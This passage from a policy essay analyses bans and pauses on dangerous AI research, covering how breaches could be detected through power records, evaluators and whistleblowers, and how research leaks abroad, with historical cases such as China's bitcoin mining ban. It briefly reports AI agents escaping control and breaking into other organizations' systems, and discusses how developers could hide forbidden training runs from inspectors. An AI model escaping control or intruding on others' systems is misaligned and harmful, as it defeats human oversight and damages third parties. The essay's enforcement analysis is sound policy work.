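Lawmakers could instead forbid an outcome, such as losing control of a model or letting it break into someone else's computers. Nobody would then need to define superintelligence or count operations, and harmless research would be almost unaffected because the law would apply only after something had gone wrong.

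A law that punished only actual disasters would leave most reckless research untouched. If twenty companies each run a project with a 5% chance of disaster, on average one will cause a disaster, and the other nineteen will have broken no law, though they were just as reckless. And if the disaster is bad enough, punishment will come too late to matter.

A law could treat a small failure as a warning and make the company stop the work involved until it had fixed the cause. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted to failures of this kind, in which their models had got into other organizations' systems. California's plan would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the company wasn't acting. But a company that expects a report to halt its research has less reason to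 look for failures, so the law would have to punish concealment much more heavily than the failure itself.

No single criterion is enough. It is probably most sensible to use training compute to decide which companies an agency watches, and capability tests and rules about methods to decide what those companies may do. The Sanders–Casar bill works a little like this, with its 10^25 compute threshold leading to a charter. This arrangement would still leave out a small company with a clever idea, which might never reach the threshold.

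### A pause is different from a permanent ban

Under a temporary pause, companies know the race will start again, so they can prepare by buying chips, hiring researchers, and collecting ideas from experiments small enough to be legal.

Suppose a training run would take eight months on the chips a company has today. If the government imposes a one-year pause and the company quadruples its chips during that time, the run will take two months once the pause ends. The company will finish 14 months from today instead of eight, so the 12-month pause delays the result by only six months. If its researchers also halve the computing needed, the run will take one month and the delay will be five. The companies with the most money to spend on chips would have the largest lead when the pause ended.

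Another of Sanders's bills would make stockpiling harder. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, introduced in March 2026, would halt building and upgrading large AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws (Congress.wiki, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Chips are of limited use without a building and a power supply. But the bill would also restrict data centers that only serve existing models to customers, and it would not stop companies from stockpiling ideas.

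A pause also makes cheating more attractive than a permanent ban does. A company that secretly trains a forbidden model during a pause can release it as soon as the pause ends, before its rivals can train theirs. Under a permanent ban, it could never openly sell the model. If being unable to sell the model cut the value of the lead from 10 to 7 in the two-company example, the companies would be in an assurance game even without a penalty.

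This advantage is limited because a company might believe that superintelligence would be enormously valuable even if kept secret. Congress can also repeal a permanent ban, so companies that expect a repeal will treat the ban as a pause of unknown length and stockpile anyway.

A pause can still be worth having if people use the time well. Anthropic says the six-week delay to its next model helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were. But if a year's pause delays dangerous capabilities by six months and safety work continues throughout, society gains six more months of safety work before those capabilities arrive.

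The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed end date, which makes it harder for companies to time their purchases and gives them a good reason to help the new department hire people and write rules quickly. A president who wanted to encourage superintelligence could staff the department fast and approve lenient rules, while one who opposed AI could leave posts empty and keep the pause going for years.

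### What chip and power records can show

Any of these rules needs a way to catch companies that break it. According to Scientific American, when Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, it accepted that there would need to be a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

Large training runs are the easiest thing to look for. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips about 29 days and draws about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. Because a developer needs suppliers for the chips and electricity and a building to house them, sales records and electricity bills could reveal a large data center that its owner had never declared. Sanders's data center bill would require the Energy Department to publish a detailed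 report on every AI data center each quarter, and would give it powers to inspect sites and demand documents.

An experiment of 10^22 operations needs only ten of the same chips for 29 days. Together they draw 14 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, so no electricity company would notice.

These records are also much less useful for finding a secret project inside a frontier developer. If a company openly runs a million chips, a forbidden run on 10,000 of them uses 1% of the company's power, and daily changes in customer demand could easily hide it. The meter shows how much electricity the chips draw but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, which makes a run of a given size harder to spot.

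Inspectors would need to know what a company's chips were computing. The company could log every job and save copies of each model during training. An inspector could then choose part of the logged work, rerun it, and check that it produced the model the company had declared and accounted for the chips' time. Companies would object to showing outsiders their most valuable secrets, and someone would have to check that the log covered every chip.

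Even occasional inspections could be enough for a large run. Suppose the million chips sit in 100 halls, a forbidden run occupies one hall for 29 days, and inspectors check one hall a day at random. They have about a 25% chance of finding the run, or about 44% if they check two halls a day. For a company with assets of 8, 25% is close to the lower threshold in the earlier example, and 44% is comfortably above the higher one. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right hall recognizes the forbidden work. An experiment on ten chips for one afternoon would almost certainly go undetected.

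### What evaluators can see

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies, where they could enter the offices, use internal systems, read risk assessments, and examine finished models and the training that produced them. They could learn what an experiment is for, which records of power use can't show. They might also hear about a forbidden project while it is still being planned, and an authority that can stop projects would need that early warning.

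Who receives the evaluators' findings matters as much as what the evaluators see, because a finding that stays inside the company can't lead to a penalty. Khanna's auditors would report directly to the new federal agency. California would license its evaluators and receive their findings unredacted. Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators could publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

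Wiblin reports that there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. The labs' work is also growing much faster than anyone could train people to check it. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr, so each evaluator on a team of 30 would have to check about 1,000 of them. The evaluators would have to rely on other AI models to read most of what the agents did, and those models might miss things or come from the company under inspection. An evaluator at the main office also can't see a secret project at an undisclosed site.

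### What whistleblowers can see

Employees know things that no record shows, such as a new training method or an instruction to keep an experiment out of the log. Miotti included whistleblower protections in the 2023 treaty proposal, and AI companies employ an unusual number of people who might use those protections. A researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind backed the Sanders–Casar bill under their own names, according to the Los Angeles Times.

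The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If 50 people know about a forbidden project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With five people it is about 10%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a company would choose people it trusted for a secret project, so these figures are probably too high.

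Punishing companies by dissolving them could discourage employees from reporting breaches. An employee who owns shares in an AI company would lose their value by exposing a serious breach, and would probably lose the job as well. A reward paid out of the company's assets would help, though it might attract false accusations.

Whistleblowing would become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, which is the danger the ban is meant to prevent. Each project would need fewer people, so fewer could report it. If five people and a few thousand AI agents can do what once took 50 people, the chance of a leak in this example falls from 64% to 10%.

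### What reporting duties can show

A reporting duty reveals only what a company knows and is willing to write down. California's plan would cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to two, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Quarterly reports on computing power have a similar gap, since a company could start and finish a 29-day run between reports.

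Reports are still useful because filing a false one would be a second offence that is easier to prove. A prosecutor might struggle to show that an experiment counted as recursive self-improvement, but could show much more easily that a company had reported using 5% of its computing power on AI-run research when its records showed 20%. Reports also give inspectors, evaluators and employees something to compare with what they see. California's plan would go further and make companies prove they had complied, so missing records would count against them.

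These methods work best together. Suppose inspectors have a 25% chance of finding a large forbidden run, evaluators have a 30% chance, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 employees reports it. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 81%. They wouldn't be fully independent, because a company could avoid all three by hiding its project in an undeclared building with a few loyal staff.

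If the breach is a small experiment, the chance of finding it might be 1% for inspectors, 5% for evaluators and 10% for a team of five. The combined chance is only about 15%, which is too low for any fine to deter a company with assets of 8, even if officials punished every breach they found.

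## How research moves when one country bans it

Even if officials caught every breach at home, they would have little power over a laboratory in another country. The objection that banned research moves elsewhere is older than today's frontier developers. Critics first raised it against plans to give up several technologies at once.

### The objection from 2000 to 2026

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then have copied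 them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. Joy expected that verifying that people had given up commercial technologies would be difficult but not impossible.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He shared many of Joy's fears but thought that abandoning whole fields would push the work underground, beyond the influence of ethics or regulation, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" for companies and nations in a competitive world.

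Kurzweil did support narrow prohibitions, or "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Such a rule leaves researchers plenty of legal work, so fewer of them have a reason to leave the country or hide what they do. By the same reasoning, a ban on AI models running AI research should drive away fewer people than a ban on all advanced AI.

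In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis applied the objection to AI, arguing that if the United States gave up the technology, rogue nations would have even more reason to develop it, because of the military advantage. He thought inspectors could not verify a treaty, because people could do AI research in a garage, without the infrastructure needed to build a nuclear bomb. He also expected a country to struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. He wanted the government to fund research on "friendly" AI instead, in the hope that safe systems would get a head start and help to contain dangerous ones.

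The argument that people could carry on banned research in a garage no longer works for the largest models, but it is still a good one for small experiments, which need only a few chips.

Supporters of AI development repeated the objection when Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wrote in ITIF (2026) that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." He argued that Americans would lose medical and economic benefits, China would gain a strategic advantage, and the underlying risks would remain.

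These arguments make a serious case. A ban could leave the world in more danger than before if it stops the people most willing to obey it, less careful people carry on, and the country that passed the law loses its influence over how they do the work. But the research can move in several ways, and a ban affects each differently.

### Three ways for research to move

A company can move its laboratory, or just the banned project, to a country that allows the research. It can also stay and obey the ban while some of its researchers take jobs abroad and its investors fund foreign laboratories. Even if nobody moves, foreign companies that were already doing the research may take the lead.

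Researchers don't necessarily move abroad when a ban stops their work. Many have families and friends to consider, and some signed the July petition because they wanted a way to slow down. Those who do move may get less done because they have far fewer chips. If 40 out of 100 researchers emigrated and each achieved half as much as before, they would replace only 20% of the research that the ban stopped. Money is easier to move than people, but investors still need to find a foreign company that can use it.

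When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese wouldn't pause, he was mainly worried about foreign companies taking the lead. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. A ban in the United States changes who is ahead, which may matter enormously to a government worried about Chinese military power. But that is a different problem from an increase in dangerous research, and the ban doesn't add to the danger from research that Chinese companies would have done anyway.

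### When moving is cheaper than obeying

In the two-company example, suppose each company can also move its project to a country that doesn't punish the research, at a cost of m. This cost includes new offices and computers, lost time, and the loss of researchers who refuse to go. Moving is worth 8 − m if the rival abstains and 3 − m if the rival proceeds, compared with 8 − e and 3 − e for breaking the law at home.

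A company that wants to proceed will choose the less burdensome way, so the ban deters only as much as the smaller of e and m. The earlier thresholds of 2 and 3 now apply to that smaller number.

| Expected penalty (e) | Cost of moving (m) | Smaller of the two | What each company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Stays and breaks the law |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Abstains |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Does what the rival does |
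| 4 | 1 | 1 | Moves and proceeds |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | Moves and proceeds |

Once companies lose less by moving abroad than by breaking the law at home, harsher penalties achieve nothing. If they lose 1 by moving, they leave whether the expected penalty is 4 or 40. Harsher penalties could even backfire slightly, because a company that would have hidden its project at home, where inspectors might have found it, may work openly abroad instead.

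Companies may also differ in how easily they can move. Suppose the expected penalty is 4, and moving would lower company A's payoff by 1 and company B's by 5. A moves whatever B does, and gets 7. B then abstains, because it gets 0 by abstaining and −1 by breaking the law at home. The ban has stopped one of the two projects, but it has given the lead to the company that could move more easily.

If AI companies can relocate as easily as Askell and colleagues thought, the cost of moving, m, is small. A company might not even have to move its staff, since it could rent chips in another country and control a training run from its usual office. If the law covered only computers inside the country, moving would cost little more than renting the chips. Lawmakers can raise this cost, for example by applying the law to what their own companies do abroad.

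Companies have a good reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave, since lawmakers who believe them may drop the ban. Moving is also risky if the new country might pass its own ban. Suppose moving lowers a company's payoff by 1, and there is a 50% chance that the new country bans the research before the company benefits from it. If its rival abstains, the company ends up with 7 if there is no second ban and 5 if there is one. Its average payoff is (7 + 5)/2 = 6, the same as if it had stayed and obeyed. If the chance of a second ban is above 50%, the company does better to stay.

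### How much of the research reappears

Leakage is the share of the research stopped at home that reappears in other countries because of the ban. Suppose companies at home do 100 units of dangerous research a year and companies abroad do 10. This ratio is plausible because the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China in late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If a ban stops all 100 units at home and research abroad rises from 10 units to 40, the extra 30 units replace 30% of the research stopped at home. Leakage is therefore 30%, and total research falls by 70 units a year.

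If research is equally dangerous everywhere, the total danger falls from 110 to 40. But foreign companies might be more careless. If each unit of work abroad is k times as dangerous as a unit at home, the ban removes 100 units of danger and adds 30k. The total rises only if

k > 100/30 ≈ 3.3

The 10 units of research that foreign companies were already doing don't affect this result, because they would happen with or without the ban. With leakage of 10%, work abroad would have to be more than 10 times as dangerous as work at home for the ban to backfire, and with leakage of 50%, more than twice as dangerous. With leakage of 100%, the ban backfires if foreign companies are even slightly more careless.

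Some evidence suggests that k is above 1. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anyone can download the model, and Z.ai can't enforce safeguards on the copies. But the evaluation measured how easily people could misuse a finished model, which is weak evidence of how likely a laboratory is to lose control of its own research. The agents that escaped and attacked other organizations in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Researchers who moved abroad from American companies would presumably be about as careful as they were before, which would bring the average back towards 1.

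This calculation can be badly misleading if the danger depends only on the most advanced project. Suppose the first system to reach some level of capability will cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Without a ban, companies at home would reach that level in 24 months and the best foreign company in 30. If the foreign company continues at the same speed, the ban stops most of the world's research but delays the catastrophe by only six months.

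Something similar happens if nearly all the danger comes from the most careless project. Suppose nine careful companies at home each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one reckless company abroad has a 20% chance. The combined risk is about 27%. A ban that stops all nine careful companies, with no leakage, reduces it only to 20%.

Leakage can also grow over time. Foreign companies might replace only 5 units in the first year, while they order chips and look for electricity, but 60 units a year by the fifth. A one-year pause would then avoid most of the leakage that a permanent ban would eventually cause.

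### How far behind the followers are

If nobody moves abroad, the effect of a ban depends on how far behind foreign companies are. Most published measurements of this gap compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these measurements are a reasonable guide to how far behind China is.

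The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it scored 337 on an index combining several tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability seems larger. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

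The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. When Moonshot released an earlier model in July, thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

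These figures also leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leading company held a model for four months before releasing it, a public gap of three months would be an actual gap of seven.

It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is closing. In hacking, it narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. But on a broader measure of capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI noted that the four-month gap was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

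A lead of a few months would easily survive ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten estimated that requirements such as testing, disclosure and outside audits would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. A ban, however, stops the leaders from using their advantage at all. If the followers continue at their current speed, they will catch up within three to ten months and then move ahead.

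### Would the followers slow down?

If the leading companies stopped producing better models, the companies following them might slow down too, because there would soon be nothing new to copy. Followers can learn from a leader's products which ideas work, and they can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Joy made a similar point about biological weapons, which were hard to create but easy to copy.

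Suppose the leaders are 12 months away from some dangerous capability and the followers are six months behind them. If a ban stops the leaders, the followers can still learn from the leaders' existing models and catch up in six months. If they then continue at the old speed, they will reach the dangerous capability 18 months from now, six months later than the leaders would have without the ban. If they continue at half that speed, the remaining work will take 24 months instead of 12, so they will reach it 30 months from now, a delay of 18 months.

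The followers have so little computing power that they may depend on the leaders' research. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold disadvantage should put a country one to two years behind, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate, but most measurements show a gap of less than ten months. Copying could explain why the gap is smaller than expected. Astral Codex Ten described China's strategy as "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen American advances keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

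The gap has also been fairly stable while the technology has changed a lot. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95, according to Raschka. If the followers were working independently, we might expect them to fall far behind or overtake at some point. But leaders and followers read the same published research and benefit from the same improvements in chips, which could keep them close without any copying.

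The strongest evidence that some Chinese companies would keep making progress if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped is how well they do their own research. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says distillation, or training on another model's outputs, contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, model design and training environments. Even thezvi, who thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success, said it was nowhere near the whole explanation. DeepSeek had earlier released a reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before answering, before many American companies did.

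Foreign companies could also gain customers from a ban. Open-weight models are already popular because they are cheap. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said they could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If they became the best models as well as the cheapest, their developers could spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers. These gains would count as leakage because the ban would have caused them. American companies could still keep many of their customers for a while by selling their existing models.

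Recursive self-improvement would make copying less important. A follower needs to learn from the leaders only until its own models can do AI research well, and after that it might speed up without help. If the leaders stop just before that point, their last models could be enough for the followers to reach it. Stopping early, while the followers still have a lot to learn, would therefore be better.

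The followers would probably slow down, though nobody knows by how much, because copying seems to account for some of their progress. They could also choose to slow down. Grace observed that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without a formal agreement, and a foreign government might take an American ban as a sign that the danger was real. If research abroad fell as a result, leakage would be negative.

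People can therefore estimate leakage, and anyone who says that banned research "simply migrates" is assuming that leakage is close to 100%. Grace criticized a common habit of treating any pressure above zero as unlimited, which makes a rule seem worthless if it misses some dangerous projects. In the example above, research abroad would have to grow from 10 units a year to 110 to replace everything the ban had stopped. Foreign companies would need roughly eleven times as many chips, unless they found much more efficient methods or American companies could send their own chips abroad. If foreign companies doubled their research, leakage would be 10%.

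## What happened when research was restricted before

Past restrictions give some idea of how large leakage is in practice, although none closely resembles a ban on dangerous AI research. Some were bans with penalties, while others only withdrew government money and left the work legal for anyone with other funding. They also applied to different kinds of researchers. A company can move wherever it expects to make the most money, but moving is harder for a university scientist, whose students, colleagues and laboratory are usually in one place.

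### Bitcoin mining in China

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest case of computing hardware leaving a country because of a law, although mining isn't research. Miners use specialized computers to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the bitcoin network pays new coins to whoever guesses right. Analysts measure the network's computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

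China had 44% of the world's bitcoin mining in May 2021, when its cabinet launched a crackdown aimed at financial risks, according to the news report *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites*. In June the world's mining power fell by 38%. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took this as a sign that Chinese miners had all switched off at about the same time. Mining power reached its low on 27 June, at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s). By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Two months later it reached a record 248 EH/s.

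| Share of the world's bitcoin mining | April–May 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns use the Cambridge centre's data. The last column uses data from the mining services company Luxor, reported in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), and isn't strictly comparable with the others.

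The zero for August is misleading. The Cambridge centre locates miners by the internet addresses that a few large mining groups give it, and a miner can fake an address. In September China's share jumped from zero to 22%, too fast for anyone to have built that many hidden sites. The centre thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had routed their connections through other countries over the summer. Rauchs had already doubted the figures for Ireland and Germany, where hardly anyone seems to mine. Both countries' shares fell between August and January as China's recovered. After a ban on AI research, some work that seemed to have moved abroad could likewise still be happening in the country that banned it.

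If the network had about 194 EH/s before the ban, Chinese miners had about 85 EH/s and everyone else had about 109. In January 2022, China had about 40 and everyone else had about 148. China had lost about 45 EH/s and the rest of the world had gained about 39, so leakage was roughly 85%. The ban probably didn't cause all of that gain, because mining was already leaving China. China's share had been as high as 76% in September 2019, and Rauchs noted that it was falling sharply even before the crackdown. American miners had also increased their capacity by two-thirds in the first half of 2021.

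Bitcoin's unusual payment system encourages miners to replace lost computing power, because the network pays out a fixed number of coins about every ten minutes, however many machines compete for them. When 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine soon earns about 1.6 times as many coins, so adding machines in other countries becomes profitable even if no Chinese machines are moved abroad. AI companies competing for the same customers would similarly gain if a rival left, but they have no guaranteed fixed payout.

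About half of China's mining seems to have survived the ban. Miners hid by spreading out over many small sites and using electricity from outside the public grid. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (October 2025) reported that brokers were still shipping large batches of machines to Xinjiang, a remote region with plenty of energy, although nobody could confirm where they ended up. Philpot put China's hidden mining at about 115 EH/s in mid-2026, down 8% in a year as the authorities closed sites in Xinjiang. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, about what a fairly efficient recent model needs, they draw 2.3 gigawatts, over 160 times the power used by a training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100 chips. China's government has far more power over its citizens than most governments do, and after five years it has either not found these machines or not shut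 them down.

Some of the miners who left faced restrictions in their new countries too. Kazakhstan's share of mining more than doubled by August 2021, but by that winter the country was short of electricity. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners, and by 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the world's top ten mining countries.

The move may also have made mining more harmful. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cited research suggesting that the ban had worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint. This is a case in which the work moved and did more damage in its new location, though it isn't evidence about AI safety.

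### Stem cell research in the United States

Scientists hope to use human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, to repair damaged organs. Obtaining them destroys an embryo, so on 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

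To find out what the limit did, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers in the field. It did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the limit didn't affect. If American stem cell research fell behind the rest of the world while American work on RNA interference didn't, the limit was the likely reason.

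American output fell behind by about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and by 29% on average from 2004 to 2007, though the gap was no longer statistically significant by 2007. But output had already fallen by 51% in 2001. Papers in this field typically appear six months to a year after the work begins, so most of that year's papers came from projects that started before the policy. Furman and colleagues suspected that uncertainty after the 2000 election had put scientists off, which would mean that the threat of a restriction reduced output nearly as much as the restriction did.

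Universities with their own money recovered first. The average loss was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the top universities had almost completely recovered after 2003. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The rules still made research slower and more expensive, because work on the newer cells needed separate staff, equipment and supplies. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said, "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field."

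Gage stayed in California and did less, which seems to have been more common than emigrating. The best-known exception was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in England in 2001. A few years later, the policy researcher Aaron Levine surveyed American scientists and found that stem cell researchers were more likely than other biomedical researchers to have job offers from abroad. But an offer doesn't show that a scientist moved, and scientists could often get around the limit by working with foreign colleagues. Furman and colleagues found that papers written jointly with foreign scientists fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone lagged for longer.

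A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant overall effect. From 1999 to 2010, Americans contributed to 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as for papers on RNA interference. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding of damage. Only 42 of the 1,847 stem cell papers in the study came out in the first five years, so even a severe early slump would hardly affect the total for the whole period.

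The study also compares a funding limit with something closer to a ban. It classes ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, as constrained, typically because the law forbade the research.

| Share of the world's papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (funding limit) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
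| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The constrained countries had less than half the share that their other research would lead us to expect, while the United States had lost nothing. This is good evidence that bans stop much more research at home than funding limits do. It isn't conclusive, because a country that forbids research on embryos probably has fewer scientists who want to do it. And Germany let its scientists import some older cell lines, so not all the constrained countries had complete bans.

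Flexible countries gained roughly the share that constrained ones lost, but this doesn't show that leakage was nearly 100%. Shares always add up to 100%, so one group's loss appears as another's gain even if nobody abroad does an extra experiment. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference in the field, which is some evidence that foreign scientists did respond. American states responded too, and were spending $250 million a year on the research by 2007. California alone accounted for 30% of American papers. Much of the movement that the federal limit caused was therefore between American states.

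### Editing embryos

Editing an embryo's DNA before pregnancy changes every cell of the future child, who can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no clear criminal penalties. In December 2019 a court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

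He Jiankui worked secretly in China rather than moving to a more permissive country, and the authorities acted only after he had made his work public. Several American scientists had known about his plans and hadn't stopped him, which suggests that colleagues may not report a forbidden project. The punishment came too late to protect the children whose embryos he had edited. It may still have deterred others, since scientists in many countries could attempt embryo editing, which takes much less equipment than training a large AI model.

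Moving abroad became a serious possibility when companies took an interest. By 2025 about 70 countries had banned embryo editing or blocked it by limiting funding, according to Fortune (2025). Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, has nevertheless raised $30 million to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Sam Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. A second start-up, led by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, is also working on embryo editing.

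Katherine Long, a reporter who investigated Preventive, told KQED that the company was considering doing the research elsewhere, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* says only that the rules there may be more flexible. The investigation, reposted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically engineered babies are banned*, also reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple who might take part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denies this and says the company is doing only preclinical work, has no couple lined up and isn't preparing to implant an embryo, according to Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive*.

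A company looking for a host is weaker evidence than one that has moved, but an American doctor has already used a similar route. John Zhang of New York wanted to help a woman who carried a fatal disease in her mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. He put her genetic material into a donor's egg in New York. Only the embryo transfer had to happen abroad, so he did that in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. In 2017, the Food and Drug Administration told Zhang that even exporting such an embryo was illegal.

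### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, making recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium had no legal force, yet there is no well-known case of a university scientist in the West openly breaking it. It lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

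The scientists were better placed to keep to a restriction than today's AI companies are. They had asked for it themselves, it covered a few kinds of experiment, and they expected it to be short. They also depended on journals and public grants, so a scientist who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Secret government programs had even less reason to take part. The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons work at the time, although it had signed a treaty against it in 1972.

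Cambridge, Massachusetts, then imposed a real ban. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier experiments, and in July 1976 the city council halted that kind of work for three months, then extended the halt. A committee of ordinary residents heard evidence from both sides and recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council made those rules law in February 1977, after a halt of about seven months.

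Some research moved elsewhere. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist who needed the new methods, left for the California Institute of Technology. In 1978 another Harvard team, led by Walter Gilbert, was trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Federal rules required a very secure laboratory for this, so the team flew to Britain to use one at Porton Down, a military site. The experiment failed because of contamination. By then the Californian company Genentech had succeeded with a gene that its partners had built from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules. The race continued despite the rules, though they affected which method succeeded first.

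Maniatis later came back to Harvard. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, opened in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the area around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. So seven months of prohibition followed by strict rules didn't drive the industry away for good. Clear rules may have helped attract companies, since a company in Cambridge knew what it was allowed to do while other towns were still arguing. But the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and might have come without any local rules.

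### Viruses, balloons and tax credits

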